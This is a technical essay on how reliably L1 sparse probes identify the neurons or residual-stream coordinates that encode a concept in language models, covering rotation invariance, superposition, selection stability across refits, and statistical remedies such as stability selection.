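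An L1 probe fitted to 300 labelled prompts will select at most 300 of a layer's 12,000 neurons, and usually far fewer. If 2,000 neurons each carry a little information about the concept, the probe will still return a short list, and that list may predict well. A short list is therefore weak evidence that the model represents the concept with only a few neurons.

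## Should a concept be sparse in the model's own coordinates?

An L1 probe can return a short, accurate list of coordinates only if a few coordinates carry most of the information about the concept. Whether they do depends on the axes the researcher uses to measure the activations. Changing the axes can turn a list of one coordinate into a list of hundreds without adding or removing any information.

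### Rotating the axes

Suppose a layer has 1,000 uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1, and the first coordinate is exactly the concept. The ideal weight vector $w$ is 1 on that coordinate and 0 on the rest. Now rotate the activations $a$ with a random matrix $Q$ that preserves all lengths and angles. The weights $Qw$ give the same output on the rotated activations as $w$ gave on the original ones:

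$$(Qw)^\top(Qa)=w^\top Q^\top Q\,a=w^\top a.$$

A dense probe can therefore predict as well as before. But $Qw$ points in a random direction. Its 1,000 squared entries still add up to 1, so a typical entry is about $1/\sqrt{1000}\approx 0.03$. The sum of their absolute values rises from 1 to

$$\sum_{j=1}^{1000}|(Qw)_j|\approx\sqrt{\frac{2\cdot 1000}{\pi}}\approx 25,$$

so the same predictions now cost 25 times as much in L1 penalty.

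No small set of rotated coordinates can replace the original coordinate. The ten with the largest weights explain only about 8% of the concept's variance, and it takes roughly 450 to explain 90%. With $\lambda=0.1$, soft thresholding gives the original coordinate a coefficient of 0.9, but after the rotation it keeps only one or two coordinates, with coefficients of around 0.01.

Unlike the L1 penalty, the L2 penalty depends only on the sum of squared weights, which rotation leaves unchanged. In *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, Ng (2004) proved that L2 logistic regression makes the same predictions after any rotation of its inputs. He also showed that it can do much worse than L1 when few coordinates are relevant. In simulations with 100 training examples and one relevant coordinate among up to 1,000, the L1 probe's error stayed very low while the L2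 probe's error approached 0.5, which is no better than guessing. The number of examples an L1 probe needs grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant coordinates, but for any rotation-invariant method there are problems where it grows at least linearly. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026) extends the limits on rotation-invariant methods to logistic regression with noisy labels and more examples than coordinates.

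These results strongly support the L1 penalty, but only if the concept lies on or near an axis. If we rotated Ng's data at random, the L2 probe would do exactly as badly as before, and the L1 probe would lose its advantage.

### Neurons and the residual stream

MLP neurons have meaningful axes because the layer applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately. For example, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero turns two neurons' values from (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which the function leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). We therefore cannot rotate the neurons without changing what the network computes. Gurnee and colleagues call such axes a *privileged basis*. They also explain that training might align features with neurons because two features that share a neuron interfere with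 each other when they pass through its nonlinearity.

The residual stream has no such function. Layers write to it and read from it through matrices, so we could rotate everything the layers write and undo the rotation wherever they read, and the model's outputs would stay the same. Nothing favors one set of axes over another, so a concept in the residual stream could easily look like the rotated example, with a little weight on every coordinate.

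In practice the axes are not quite arbitrary. Trained models have *outlier dimensions*, a few residual-stream coordinates with far larger values than the rest. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) ruled out layer normalisation and rounding errors as causes and tentatively attributed the outliers to Adam, the optimiser used to train many language models. Adam divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of that parameter's gradient size, so its behaviour depends on the axes. In *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) reproduced the outliers in a model of 12 million parameters and found no privileged basis when they trained with plain stochastic gradient descent. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) describes a version of Adam that effectively eliminates the outliers by computing its running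 averages along rotated axes.

How closely the residual stream aligns with its coordinate axes may therefore depend on which optimiser the developer used. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) predicts that Lion and Adafactor depend on the axes as Adam does, while Muon and Shampoo do not.

How much the outliers matter to the model is less clear. *S2D* (2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that their extreme size is mostly an artefact of optimisation. But *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) cites experiments in which removing outlier dimensions significantly hurt performance. Both could be true, since a model may rely on coordinates that would not have been outliers under a different optimiser. The immediate concern for an L1 probe is that it may select outliers for their size if the activations are not standardised.

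A related problem is *massive activations*, where a few tokens have enormous values. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, found that the first token of a sentence, and a final punctuation mark or special token, often had activations orders of magnitude larger than the others. In a sentence of 20 tokens, one token with activations 100 times the usual size contributes about five times as much to the average as the other 19 together. A probe on averaged activations would then mostly reflect that token. The researchers excluded these tokens because they inflated the results.

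They then measured how well the remaining activations align with the residual stream's own coordinate axes, which they call units or neurons. For each of several linguistic properties, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word's meaning is, they picked the single coordinate that correlated best with it and tested that coordinate on held-out examples. They repeated this after random rotations, and again after a rotation trained to maximize the match. They tested 12 models from six families.

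On average, the model's own axes did better than random ones for every type of property, but the gain in correlation was only 0.02 to 0.05. The trained rotation did much better, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.78. One rotation fitted to all 16 tasks at once did about as well as a separate rotation for each task. So some axes match these properties fairly well, but researchers don't normally fit sparse probes along them.

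de Varda and colleagues also fitted dense probes with an L2 penalty. In every model, a few coordinates carried more of the weight along the model's own axes than along random ones. This gives a sparse probe on the residual stream some justification. However, being more concentrated than a random direction is a low bar, and a probe can clear it while still needing hundreds of coordinates.

The axes a model uses for its concepts also seem to be largely due to chance. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) compared small 12-layer models that differed only in their random seed and found that they represented their concepts in nearly perpendicular sets of directions. When Oskin prescribed a randomly drawn basis before training, models could adopt it with no loss of quality. A list of residual-stream coordinates from one model is therefore unlikely to carry over to another.

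### Sparse circuits in the neuron basis

The best recent evidence for using MLP neurons as coordinates comes from work on *circuits*, the parts of a model that together produce a particular behaviour. Arora and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement in Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B. Given "The secretaries near the cars", the model should score "have" higher than "has". They measured agreement as the difference between the two scores.

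They estimated each neuron's effect on that difference from 300 pairs of sentences and kept the neurons with the largest effects. On 40 held-out pairs, they then fixed all the other neurons at their average values. If the kept neurons form a good circuit, most of the preference should remain. They also ran the reverse test, fixing the kept neurons instead, which should remove the preference.

Circuits built from neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the MLP layers' outputs. This comparison is informative because the outputs are linear combinations of the same neurons, written along the axes of the residual stream. With a better method for estimating effects, about 200 neurons (counting a neuron separately at each token position) were enough for near-perfect results on both tests. The pattern also held in two Gemma 2 models.

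A sparse probe is therefore more likely to find a short list among MLP neurons than among MLP outputs. But the result doesn't show that an L1 probe would find these 200 neurons. Arora and colleagues chose neurons by their effect on the model's answer, whereas a probe selects them by how well they predict a label. The circuits also span all the layers, and most probes read only one. Finally, the circuit method keeps two neurons that do the same job if both have large effects, while the L1 penalty tends to drop one.

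A sparse circuit also doesn't imply that each neuron has one clear meaning. One of the most important neurons for the "secretaries" sentences has an automatically generated description about the Portuguese word "podem" ("they can"). The researchers found that its negative values occur on plural subjects in English, and its positive values, less cleanly, on plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. A linear probe would have to use the same coefficient for both kinds of activity.

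### Superposition

That neuron is polysemantic, and superposition predicts many more like it, even though the axes are meaningful.

Gurnee and colleagues found a clear example in the phrase "social security", which the model receives as two tokens. The phrase means something different from either word alone, so some neurons have to combine the two. They looked for neurons that respond to the phrase but not to "social" before another word or "security" after another word, and found many that separated these cases almost perfectly. But on a much wider range of text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly than to "social security".

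They then added up the activations of three such neurons from the same layer. The sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed. This works because the three neurons have little in common apart from that phrase, as in this example with invented numbers:

| Phrase | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| social security | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
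| prime factors | 1.8 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| side effects | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| magnetic field | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Every neuron responds more strongly to some other phrase than to "social security", but a threshold of 2.5 on the sum identifies the phrase without error. This arrangement suits phrases well because only one two-token phrase can end at a given token. The model never has to represent "social security" and "prime factors" at the same position, so their signals do not interfere.

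A sparse probe for "social security" could therefore use few neurons and be extremely accurate even though none of them means "social security". The probe relies on the three neurons being active together, so an auditor would be wrong to reject it after looking up neuron A and finding "prime factors", even though that neuron has nothing to do with the concept on its own.

Looking only at a neuron's strongest activations can also mislead. For one polysemantic neuron in the smallest model, 16 of the 20 strongest examples in 10 billion tokens of training text were German words beginning with "Schönhe". An auditor who saw only those examples would miss the many unrelated phrases that also activate the neuron.

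The number of neurons the probe selects depends partly on the negative examples. If the dataset contains only phrases with "social" or "security" in them, one neuron may be enough to detect "social security". With ordinary text as negatives, the probe may need three. Even three may be too few to describe how the model represents the phrase. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the model benefits from a wide gap between the phrase and everything else, so it may use many more neurons than a classifier needs to tell them apart.

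The three neurons might also each have a clear meaning of their own and together represent a concept such as "living female soccer player". The probe's coefficients would look much the same in both cases, so someone has to examine each neuron on a broad range of text to tell the cases apart.

The neuron basis still has some use. Gurnee and colleagues found that the 50 best single neurons for these phrases were better predictors than the 50 best directions from a random basis.

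### Correlated coordinates and copies across layers

There are signs that residual-stream coordinates are often correlated, which makes an L1 probe's selection less reliable. In the late layers of GPT-2 XL, de Varda and colleagues found that all the coordinates share a component along one common direction. Oskin measured the *participation ratio*, which estimates how many dimensions the activations effectively use:

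$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_i\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ here are the variances along the activations' principal directions. In the middle of his 768-dimensional models, the ratio was roughly 10 to 25.

If all coordinates had the same variance, the average squared correlation between them would be about 1/PR. Participation ratios of 25 and 10 would correspond to typical correlations of about 0.2 and 0.3. The irrepresentable condition can fail at a correlation of 0.25 with only four relevant coordinates. This evidence is indirect, because a few coordinates with very large variance could also produce a low ratio.

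The residual stream produces near copies more directly. Layers only add to it, so a coordinate at one layer equals the same coordinate at the previous layer plus an update. If the update is uncorrelated with the old value and has a fifth of its standard deviation, the correlation between the old and new values is $1/\sqrt{1+0.2^2}\approx 0.98$. After ten such updates, the correlation with the original value is still about 0.82.

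A researcher who joins the activations of several layers into one long vector therefore gives the probe a series of near copies. With a correlation of 0.98, 200 examples and unit noise, the previous section's formula for near copies gives about an 8% chance that the copy from the wrong layer scores higher, and each further layer adds another candidate. So if the probe selects a coordinate from layer 14, that is poor evidence that the concept belongs to that layer in particular. Fitting a separate probe to each layer avoids this competition.

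Oskin found that a single rotation accounts for most of the change in the positions of concepts from one layer to the next, with an $R^2$ of 0.93. A later layer may therefore hold nearly the same information as an earlier one, spread across different coordinates. A table of pairwise correlations could miss this duplication, but the duplication can still violate the irrepresentable condition, which depends on how well several coordinates together reproduce another.

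MLP neurons in different layers can read the same information from the residual stream, although they don't copy one another directly because they aren't running sums. Some studies, including the hallucination study on Gemma 3 4B, pool neurons across all layers. Gurnee and colleagues warn that searching for the sparsest classifier may leave out important neurons that are redundant within the dataset. They recommend repeatedly removing the selected neurons and refitting the probe to find the others.

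## Do L1 probes find the same coordinates when they are fitted again?

If correlation makes an L1 probe's selection partly arbitrary, the selected set should change when a researcher fits the probe again on different data. The usual measure of overlap between two sets is the *Jaccard index*, the number of coordinates in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. Two sets of 60 coordinates that share 50 have an index of 50/70, or about 0.71. Two sets of equal size with an index of $J$ share a fraction $2J/(1+J)$ of their members, so an index of 0.5 means they share two thirds.

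To refit a probe on different data, researchers can resample the same dataset or use a new dataset for the same concept. Resampling shows how much the selected coordinates depend on which examples happened to be in the sample. A new dataset is usually a harder test because it also changes whatever happens to accompany the concept, such as the topic of the texts.

### The sentiment neuron and later selectors

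Researchers have used L1 probes to find individual neurons since at least 2017, when Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a recurrent network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. They fitted an L1 classifier to the network's 4,096 units to tell positive text from negative, and found that a single unit, which became known as the sentiment neuron, carried most of the signal. In 2019, Fahim Dalvi and colleagues used the elastic net instead and ranked neurons by the size of their coefficients.

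Gurnee and colleagues applied sparse probes much more widely in 2023. They probed for over 100 features, from programming languages to people's occupations, in seven models from Pythia, a suite of open models by the research group EleutherAI. They considered five ways of picking $k$ neurons for a probe. The last column of the table gives the behaviour one would expect from each when two neurons are near copies:

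| Selector | How it picks neurons | Near copies |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | Ranks neurons by the gap between their averages in the two classes | Ranks both about equally |
| Mutual information | Ranks neurons by how much their value reveals about the label | Ranks both about equally |
| L1 coefficient size | Fits an L1 probe and ranks neurons by absolute coefficient | Usually favours one |
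| Adaptive thresholding | Fits a probe, keeps the largest coefficients, refits on those neurons, and repeats with smaller and smaller $k$ | Tends to drop one as $k$ falls |
| Optimal sparse probing | Searches for the best set of $k$ neurons and proves that no other set fits better | Keeps one, unless the second adds more than any other neuron |

The first two selectors score each neuron separately, so the top ten could all carry versions of the same signal. The other three select neurons jointly, which gives a more varied set but leaves out neurons that duplicate those already chosen, an omission Gurnee and colleagues warn about. Whichever selector they used, they then refitted a logistic probe on the chosen neurons alone, so shrinkage during selection did not affect the final coefficients.

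The optimal search addresses an old objection to probing, that a poor result may come from a poor ranking of neurons rather than a lack of information in them. But the search is feasible only for small $k$, and Gurnee and colleagues first discarded all but the neurons with the largest mean differences, so the chosen set is proven optimal only among the neurons that remained. The proof also applies only to the sample used. If two neurons are near copies of each other, the best and second-best sets fit almost equally well, and another sample may reverse their order.

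### Fifteen fits in BERT

Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, measured how often a probe selects the same coordinates when it is fitted again. BERT is an older Google model that encodes text instead of generating it. They trained probes on its activations to distinguish human writing from the output of one text generator at a time. The six generators were GPT-4, GPT-2, MPT-30B, and versions of Mistral, LLaMA and Cohere's Command that had been tuned to follow instructions. At each of BERT's 12 layers, they read the residual stream at a special token that BERT places at the start of each text. Each layer has 768 dimensions, so they had 9,216 coordinates in total, which they call neurons.

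For each generator, the L1 probe was fitted 15 times to standardised coordinates from 7,500 texts, half of them written by humans, using five-fold cross-validation with three random seeds. A fit kept between 58 and 85 coordinates on average, depending on the generator, and 45 to 62 coordinates appeared in at least 12 of the 15 fits. The average Jaccard index between two fits ranged from 0.67 for GPT-2 to 0.76 for GPT-4, so two fits typically shared 80% to 86% of their coordinates. Two random sets of this size would have an index below 0.01.

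This is more stable than one might expect, given that joining 12 layers of the residual stream gives the probe many near copies. The number of texts probably helped. With unit noise and a correlation of 0.98, the earlier formula for near copies gives the better copy an advantage of 1.4 standard deviations with 200 examples and 7.7 with the 6,000 texts in each training set. With that many texts, the probe should select the better copy in most cases.

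However, the training sets also overlap. Any two from the same five-fold split share three quarters of their texts. To see how much this matters, imagine that every selected coordinate has one rival that is exactly as good, so that chance alone decides between them. Two fits on independent samples would make the same choice half the time, for a Jaccard index of 0.33. If the samples share three quarters of their texts, the chance differences between the rivals' scores have a correlation of 0.75, and the two fits make the same choice with probability

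$$\frac12+\frac{\arcsin 0.75}{\pi}\approx 0.77.$$

The index would then be about 0.63, even though every choice is 50/50. The reported values of 0.67 to 0.76 are not far above that. They don't show that the choices were 50/50, but they don't rule out that many were close to it.

Blicharz and Grunwald also chose the penalty for its stability. Before the main analysis, they tried six penalties and six sample sizes, drawing texts at random 15 times for each combination. They compared the settings that kept at least 50 coordinates by the Jaccard index of their least stable generator, and chose the setting with the highest. The table compares that setting with two others from the same search. Each cell gives the Jaccard index, followed by the average number of coordinates selected.

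| Generator | 7,500 texts, chosen penalty | 7,500 texts, penalty ten times weaker | 1,000 texts, penalty per text similar to the chosen one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.75 (80) | 0.54 (283) | 0.28 (88) |
| GPT-2 | 0.68 (103) | 0.49 (505) | 0.19 (118) |
| MPT | 0.71 (78) | 0.48 (377) | 0.21 (90) |
| Mistral | 0.72 (78) | 0.48 (415) | 0.19 (96) |
| LLaMA | 0.75 (78) | 0.53 (310) | 0.26 (86) |
| Cohere | 0.72 (88) | 0.44 (642) | 0.13 (122) |

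A weaker penalty adds hundreds of coordinates that change from draw to draw. Tuning for accuracy favours a weak penalty, so sets of coordinates selected that way may well be less stable than the ones in this study.

With 1,000 texts (last column), the probes select about as many coordinates as at the chosen setting, but two draws share less than half of them, and in some cases only about a quarter. Part of this drop comes from the smaller sample, and part must come from the draws having a smaller share of their texts in common. Because the texts came from a pool of about 10,000, two draws of 7,500 share about 75% of their texts, while two draws of 1,000 share about 10%. Fitting the probe to two separate halves of the pool would help distinguish the two causes. Many probing studies have closer to 1,000 labelled examples than 7,500, so the last column may be a better guide to what they would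 find.

A stable set of coordinates can still leave out much of what the model represents. Blicharz and Grunwald also scored each coordinate separately, keeping those with a statistically significant AUC above 0.7 or below 0.3. For GPT-4, this method kept 491 coordinates, while the L1 probe kept 74. The two sets had a Jaccard index of 0.13, and Blicharz and Grunwald conclude that the methods select largely different coordinates.

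This seems to be a misreading, at least for GPT-4. The L1 set has 74 coordinates and the other has 491, so the index could not exceed 0.15 even if the larger set contained all of the smaller one. An index of 0.13 implies that about 64 of the 74 were in both sets. By the same calculation, roughly 70% of the L1 coordinates were in both sets for MPT, Mistral and LLaMA, but under 25% were for GPT-2 and Cohere. So for GPT-4, most of the coordinates the L1 probe selected were informative on their own, but it left out more than 400 others that were too. This fits the paper's finding that replacing the selected coordinates with average values hardly affected a dense probe for five of the six generators.

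### Hallucination neurons

The H-Neurons of Gao and colleagues are the best-known recent product of an L1 probe. Gao and colleagues asked six models trivia questions, sampled ten answers to each, and kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. Their coordinates were not raw activations. For each neuron $j$ and token $t$, they computed

$$\mathrm{CETT}_{j,t}=\frac{\lVert h_t^{(j)}\rVert}{\lVert h_t\rVert},$$

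where $h_t$ is the vector that the MLP layer adds to the residual stream and $h_t^{(j)}$ is the part of it due to neuron $j$. A very active neuron therefore gets a low score if its output weights are small. They averaged the scores over the tokens of the answer itself, and separately over the remaining tokens. The probe had to separate the answer tokens of hallucinated responses from everything else, which discourages it from selecting neurons that are active in any answer.

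The list of selected neurons also depended on the strength of the L1 penalty, which was chosen to maximise the sum of the probe's accuracy and the model's own trivia score with those neurons suppressed. Tuning the penalty for accuracy alone could easily produce a different list from the same data.

Gao and colleagues showed that their classifier also works on other sets of questions. But Cavus and colleagues point out that Gao's group did not measure whether separate fits select the same neurons. Cavus and colleagues measured this for Gemma 3 4B, using five *bootstrap* resamples of each of three question sets. A bootstrap resample contains as many examples as the original dataset, drawn from it with replacement, so some examples appear several times and others not at all.

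The average Jaccard index was 0.47 for general trivia, 0.69 for biomedical questions and 0.45 for web questions. The coin-toss comparison, which assumes that each selected neuron has one equally good alternative, gives 0.50 for bootstrap resamples because the chance differences in two of them have a correlation of 0.5. The results for general trivia and web questions are slightly below this.

These sets have only ten, eight and four neurons, so changing one neuron moves the index a lot. Two sets of four have an index of 0.6 if they share three neurons and 0.33 if they share two. The study also used only five resamples. Still, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7, in absolute value, with some neuron outside the set, which is direct evidence that the selected neurons had close substitutes. The study differs from the original because Cavus and colleagues used a fixed penalty,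 kept coefficients of both signs and labelled the answers differently. It is therefore better evidence about the method than about the particular neurons that Gao and colleagues reported.

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found similar instability in five other models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They refitted each classifier with five random seeds, and the Jaccard index averaged 0.467 and ranged from 0.35 to 0.64. They read this as moderate agreement and as a sign that the neurons reflect a real signal.

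The figure's meaning depends on what the seeds changed. If they changed the training data, the figure is close to the bootstrap results for Gemma. If they changed only the solver's random choices, it is much more troubling, because a solver that runs to convergence should return the same coefficients every time unless there are exact ties.

Some selections are more stable. *NeST* (2026) uses logistic probes to find "safety neurons", which distinguish harmful requests, and reports an average Jaccard index of 0.77 across training seeds. The index was lower for Qwen 2.5 and Phi models, at 0.63 to 0.74. Most of the neurons that differed between seeds were near the selection threshold, which is a milder problem than swapping one strong neuron for another.

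Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) built a stability test into their selection of neurons in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*. They studied a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters that invents parts of academic references, and looked for neurons that predict errors in each field of a reference, such as the title or the year. They fitted an elastic net to each of 20 random halves of the data and kept only neurons selected in more than 60% of the fits. Of about 1.77 million neurons, between 30 and 224 per field met this threshold and had positive coefficients. When they shuffled the labels and repeated the procedure, no neuron passed. This is good evidence that the selected neurons carry information about citation errors, but other neurons that are just as informative can fail the test.

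The number of neurons that L1 probes keep varies widely between these studies. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) examines medical hallucinations in four models. Its probes kept between 1,619 and 3,806 neurons and reached AUCs of 0.77 to 0.85. The probe that Cavus and colleagues fitted to biomedical questions kept only eight. The comparison is loose because the models, questions and labels all differ. But the number of "hallucination neurons" appears to depend heavily on the researcher's settings, so we should not treat it as a property of language models.

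### Comparison with random coordinates

Several studies compare the selected set with random sets of the same size instead of refitting the L1 probe. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, did this for grammaticality in six open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and made ungrammatical versions by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They joined the residual streams of all layers at each sentence's last token and fitted an L1 probe, adjusting the penalty to keep 0.01%, 0.05%, 0.1% or 0.5% of the coordinates. They then fitted L2 probes on the selected coordinates and on 30 random subsets of equal size.

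These percentages cover very small sets. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, 0.01% is about 4 coordinates and 0.5% is about 160. In Gemma 2 9B, the largest, the same percentages are about 16 and 750 coordinates. The random subsets also did well on BLiMP, a test of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The L1 probe's advantage over them was larger for smaller sets.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread across most layers, but that a small subset carries a disproportionate share of it and grammaticality may be localised to a handful of neurons. They seem right that the signal is widely spread. If the activations vary along only a few dozen directions, as Oskin's participation ratios suggest for small models, a few hundred coordinates chosen at random will capture most of those directions. We therefore learn little about which coordinates matter from the good performance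 of an L1 set that size.

The case for a handful of neurons is weaker. The advantage at 4 to 16 coordinates shows that some coordinates are much more informative than average, but hundreds of other small sets might do equally well. A better comparison would be to remove the selected coordinates, fit the L1 probe again, and measure how much less accurate the new probe is.

Gao and colleagues' comparison with random neurons has the same limit. On trivia questions, with equal numbers of correct and hallucinated answers, their classifiers were 70% to 84% accurate, compared with 56% to 68% for random neurons. For Gemma 3 4B, the selected and random sets each contained about 35 neurons. Suppose the model had 35 groups of 20 interchangeable neurons, and the probe picked one from each group arbitrarily. A random set of 35 would usually contain none of these 700 neurons, so the probe would easily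 outperform it despite these arbitrary choices.

They also did not always outperform random neurons. On questions about things that don't exist, the classifier for Llama 3.1 8B was 43% accurate, below both the random neurons (51%) and guessing.

### New datasets for the same concept

Three of these studies measured overlap both within a dataset and between datasets. The table gives the Jaccard indices:

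| Concept | Refits on the same dataset | Fits on different datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written text, in BERT | 0.67 to 0.76 | 0 to 0.24, between generators |
| Hallucination, in Gemma 3 4B | 0.45 to 0.69 | 0 to 0.29, between question sets |
| Harmful requests, averaged over several models | 0.77 | 0.90, between two prompt collections |

In BERT, the set of coordinates for GPT-4 shared no coordinates with the sets for GPT-2 or MPT. Cohere and Mistral overlapped most, sharing about 21. The sets for the four instruction-tuned generators were more like each other than like those for GPT-2 and MPT, which were not instruction-tuned. The average overlap was still well above chance, with an index of 0.07 compared with about 0.003 for random sets. But 60 coordinates from a probe fitted to GPT-4's output would mostly describe GPT-4's text, not machine-written text in general.

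Probes fitted on different datasets can select mostly different coordinates for two reasons. Both sets of coordinates may carry the same signal, in which case the choice between them is arbitrary. Or the datasets may contain different signals, in which case at least one set of coordinates does not respond to the general concept. Testing a probe from one dataset on another helps to tell these apart, because the probe should still work in the first case and fail in the second.

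The hallucination neurons in Gemma seem to carry some information that is shared across datasets and some that is specific to one. The probes for biomedical and web questions had no neurons in common, but the web probe reached an AUC of 0.81 on biomedical questions, higher than the 0.70 on its own test set. So two separate sets of neurons carry much of the same information. The biomedical probe reached an AUC of only 0.65 on web questions, so it seems to rely partly on something specific to its dataset. With its original decision threshold, the web probe did little better than guessing on biomedical questions, with an average accuracy over the two classes of 54%.

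Blicharz and Grunwald found something similar when they held out whole families of generators. They selected 91 to 125 coordinates using the other families and trained a dense probe on those coordinates alone. It was 76% to 94% accurate on the held-out family, compared with 89% to 99.7% for a probe trained on all 9,216 coordinates. Coordinates selected from several generators can evidently be used to detect new generators, even though the sets selected for individual generators differ so much.

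Vaddi and Vaddi tested more distant datasets and got much worse results. They trained hallucination probes on general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and computer code, using 1,000 questions from each domain. The average AUC was 0.78 when probes were tested on the domain they were trained on, and 0.56 when they were tested on a different one. Probes transferred better between law and science, with an average AUC of about 0.7 in each direction. In one model, a probe trained on code had an AUC of 0.21 on moral questions, which means it ranked most pairs of correct and hallucinated answers in the wrong order.

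They conclude that hallucinations in different domains involve different neurons. That may be true, but the way they labeled hallucinations suggests a simpler explanation for some of the failed transfers. In several domains, the model only had to choose between a few fixed answers, such as whether a piece of code is vulnerable, and any wrong choice counted as a "hallucination". If most of a model's mistakes come from answering "yes" too often, a probe can succeed by detecting "yes", but it would then score below chance in a domain where the model says "no" too often. A failed transfer also doesn't prove that the neurons differ, because a probe would also fail if the new domain needed different coefficients on the same neurons.

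The high overlap for harmful requests shows that a new dataset does not always change which coordinates the probe selects. Changing the prompt collection altered the selection less than changing the training seed did, which suggests that the two collections were very similar in the ways that affect the probe. Both consist of harmful prompts, so they may share the same accidental features. High overlap is therefore more convincing when the datasets differ in topic, length and source.

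## Which statistical methods make a selection more reliable?

Long before anyone probed a language model, geneticists found that Lasso selections were unstable because the activity of many genes is correlated. Statisticians have since proposed methods that change the penalty, repeat the fit many times, or attach an error rate to the result. No method can separate neurons that carry the same information, so the reliability of a selection depends largely on how the method handles them.

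### Changing the penalty

The elastic net, which spreads weight across correlated coordinates, minimises

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(y_i-\sum_{j=1}^{d}x_{ij}w_j\Big)^2+\lambda_1\sum_j|w_j|+\frac{\lambda_2}{2}\sum_j w_j^2.$$

For the earlier pair of neurons with a correlation of 0.99, the Lasso selected only the relevant neuron in about 69% of samples, with 200 examples per sample, unit noise and an L1 penalty of 0.5. If we add an L2 penalty of $\lambda_2=0.1$, the elastic net selects both neurons in over 99% of samples, with average coefficients of about 0.28 and 0.19. A much smaller L2 penalty, such as 0.001, would leave the result close to the Lasso's.

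The selection is now stable, but it always includes an irrelevant neuron. The elastic net guarantees that near copies get similar coefficients, whether or not they are relevant, and the list grows with the number of copies. If ten relevant neurons had twenty near copies each, an auditor could get a list of about 200 neurons.

The *adaptive Lasso*, which Hui Zou proposed in 2006, uses a first fit to set the penalties for a second. If the first fit gives coordinate $j$ a coefficient of $\tilde w_j$, the penalty on its new coefficient $w_j$ is $\lambda|w_j|/|\tilde w_j|$. The second fit therefore shrinks coefficients less if they were large in the first, and excludes coordinates whose first coefficient was zero. With a good enough first fit, the probability of selecting the correct coordinates approaches 1 as the data grow, even when the irrepresentable condition fails.

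Much depends on that first fit. In the earlier example with true coefficients of 2, 3 and 0, the second fit can leave out the irrelevant $x_3$ only if

$$\frac{1}{\tilde w_3}>\frac23\Big(\frac{1}{\tilde w_1}+\frac{1}{\tilde w_2}\Big).$$

With $\lambda=0.1$ in the first fit, the left side is 3.3 and the right side is 0.64, so the method works. With $\lambda=0.5$, they are 0.67 and 1.78, and $x_3$ remains selected. *A Stable Lasso* (Nouraie, Zhu and Muller, 2025) points out that starting from Lasso coefficients can reinforce the Lasso's own instability. Starting from each coordinate's separate effect is reliable only when relevant and irrelevant coordinates are weakly correlated, which is unlikely in a language model.

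A simpler correction is to refit the probe on the selected coordinates without the L1 penalty. This removes the shrinkage, so coefficient sizes are easier to compare. A logistic refit may still need a small L2 penalty to keep the coefficients finite when the classes separate perfectly.

However, a refit can't correct a bad selection. In the same three-coordinate example, a penalty of 0.5 keeps all three coordinates, and a refit with unlimited data returns coefficients of exactly 2, 3 and 0. A penalty of 1 drops the relevant $x_1$, and the refit then gives 1.4 to $x_2$ and 2.4 to the irrelevant $x_3$. With near copies, the refit only enlarges the coefficient of whichever copy the L1 probe kept.

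### Stability selection

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2009), in *Stability Selection*, replaced the single fit with many:

1. Draw half of the examples at random, without replacement.
2. Fit the Lasso to that half, with a penalty or range of penalties fixed in advance, and record which coordinates it selects.
3. Repeat this about 100 times.
4. Compute each coordinate's *selection frequency*, the share of fits that selected it. With a range of penalties, use its highest frequency at any one of them.
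5. Keep the coordinates whose frequency is at least a threshold $t$, usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann illustrated stability selection on 4,088 bacterial genes that might affect vitamin production. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across samples, so that only those six could be related to the target. A Lasso tuned by cross-validation selected 14 of the shuffled genes. When they instead ranked genes by how often the Lasso selected them across random subsamples, the top four were all unshuffled.

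The method also comes with a bound on errors. Let $p$ be the number of coordinates, $q$ the average number that a fit on half the data selects (over the whole range of penalties), and $V$ the number of irrelevant coordinates that pass the threshold. Then

$$E[V]\le\frac{q^2}{(2t-1)\,p}.$$

The bound assumes that the irrelevant coordinates are *exchangeable*, so they all have the same chance of selection. It also assumes that the Lasso does no worse than random guessing. An irrelevant coordinate then enters any one fit with probability at most $q/p$.

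If the data are split into two disjoint halves, the two fits are independent, so an irrelevant coordinate enters both with probability at most $(q/p)^2$. A coordinate with selection frequency $t$ is missing from a share $1-t$ of the first halves and the same share of the second halves, so it must enter both fits in at least a share $2t-1$ of the splits. By Markov's inequality, an irrelevant coordinate reaches that share with probability at most $(q/p)^2/(2t-1)$. Summing over at most $p$ irrelevant coordinates gives the bound.

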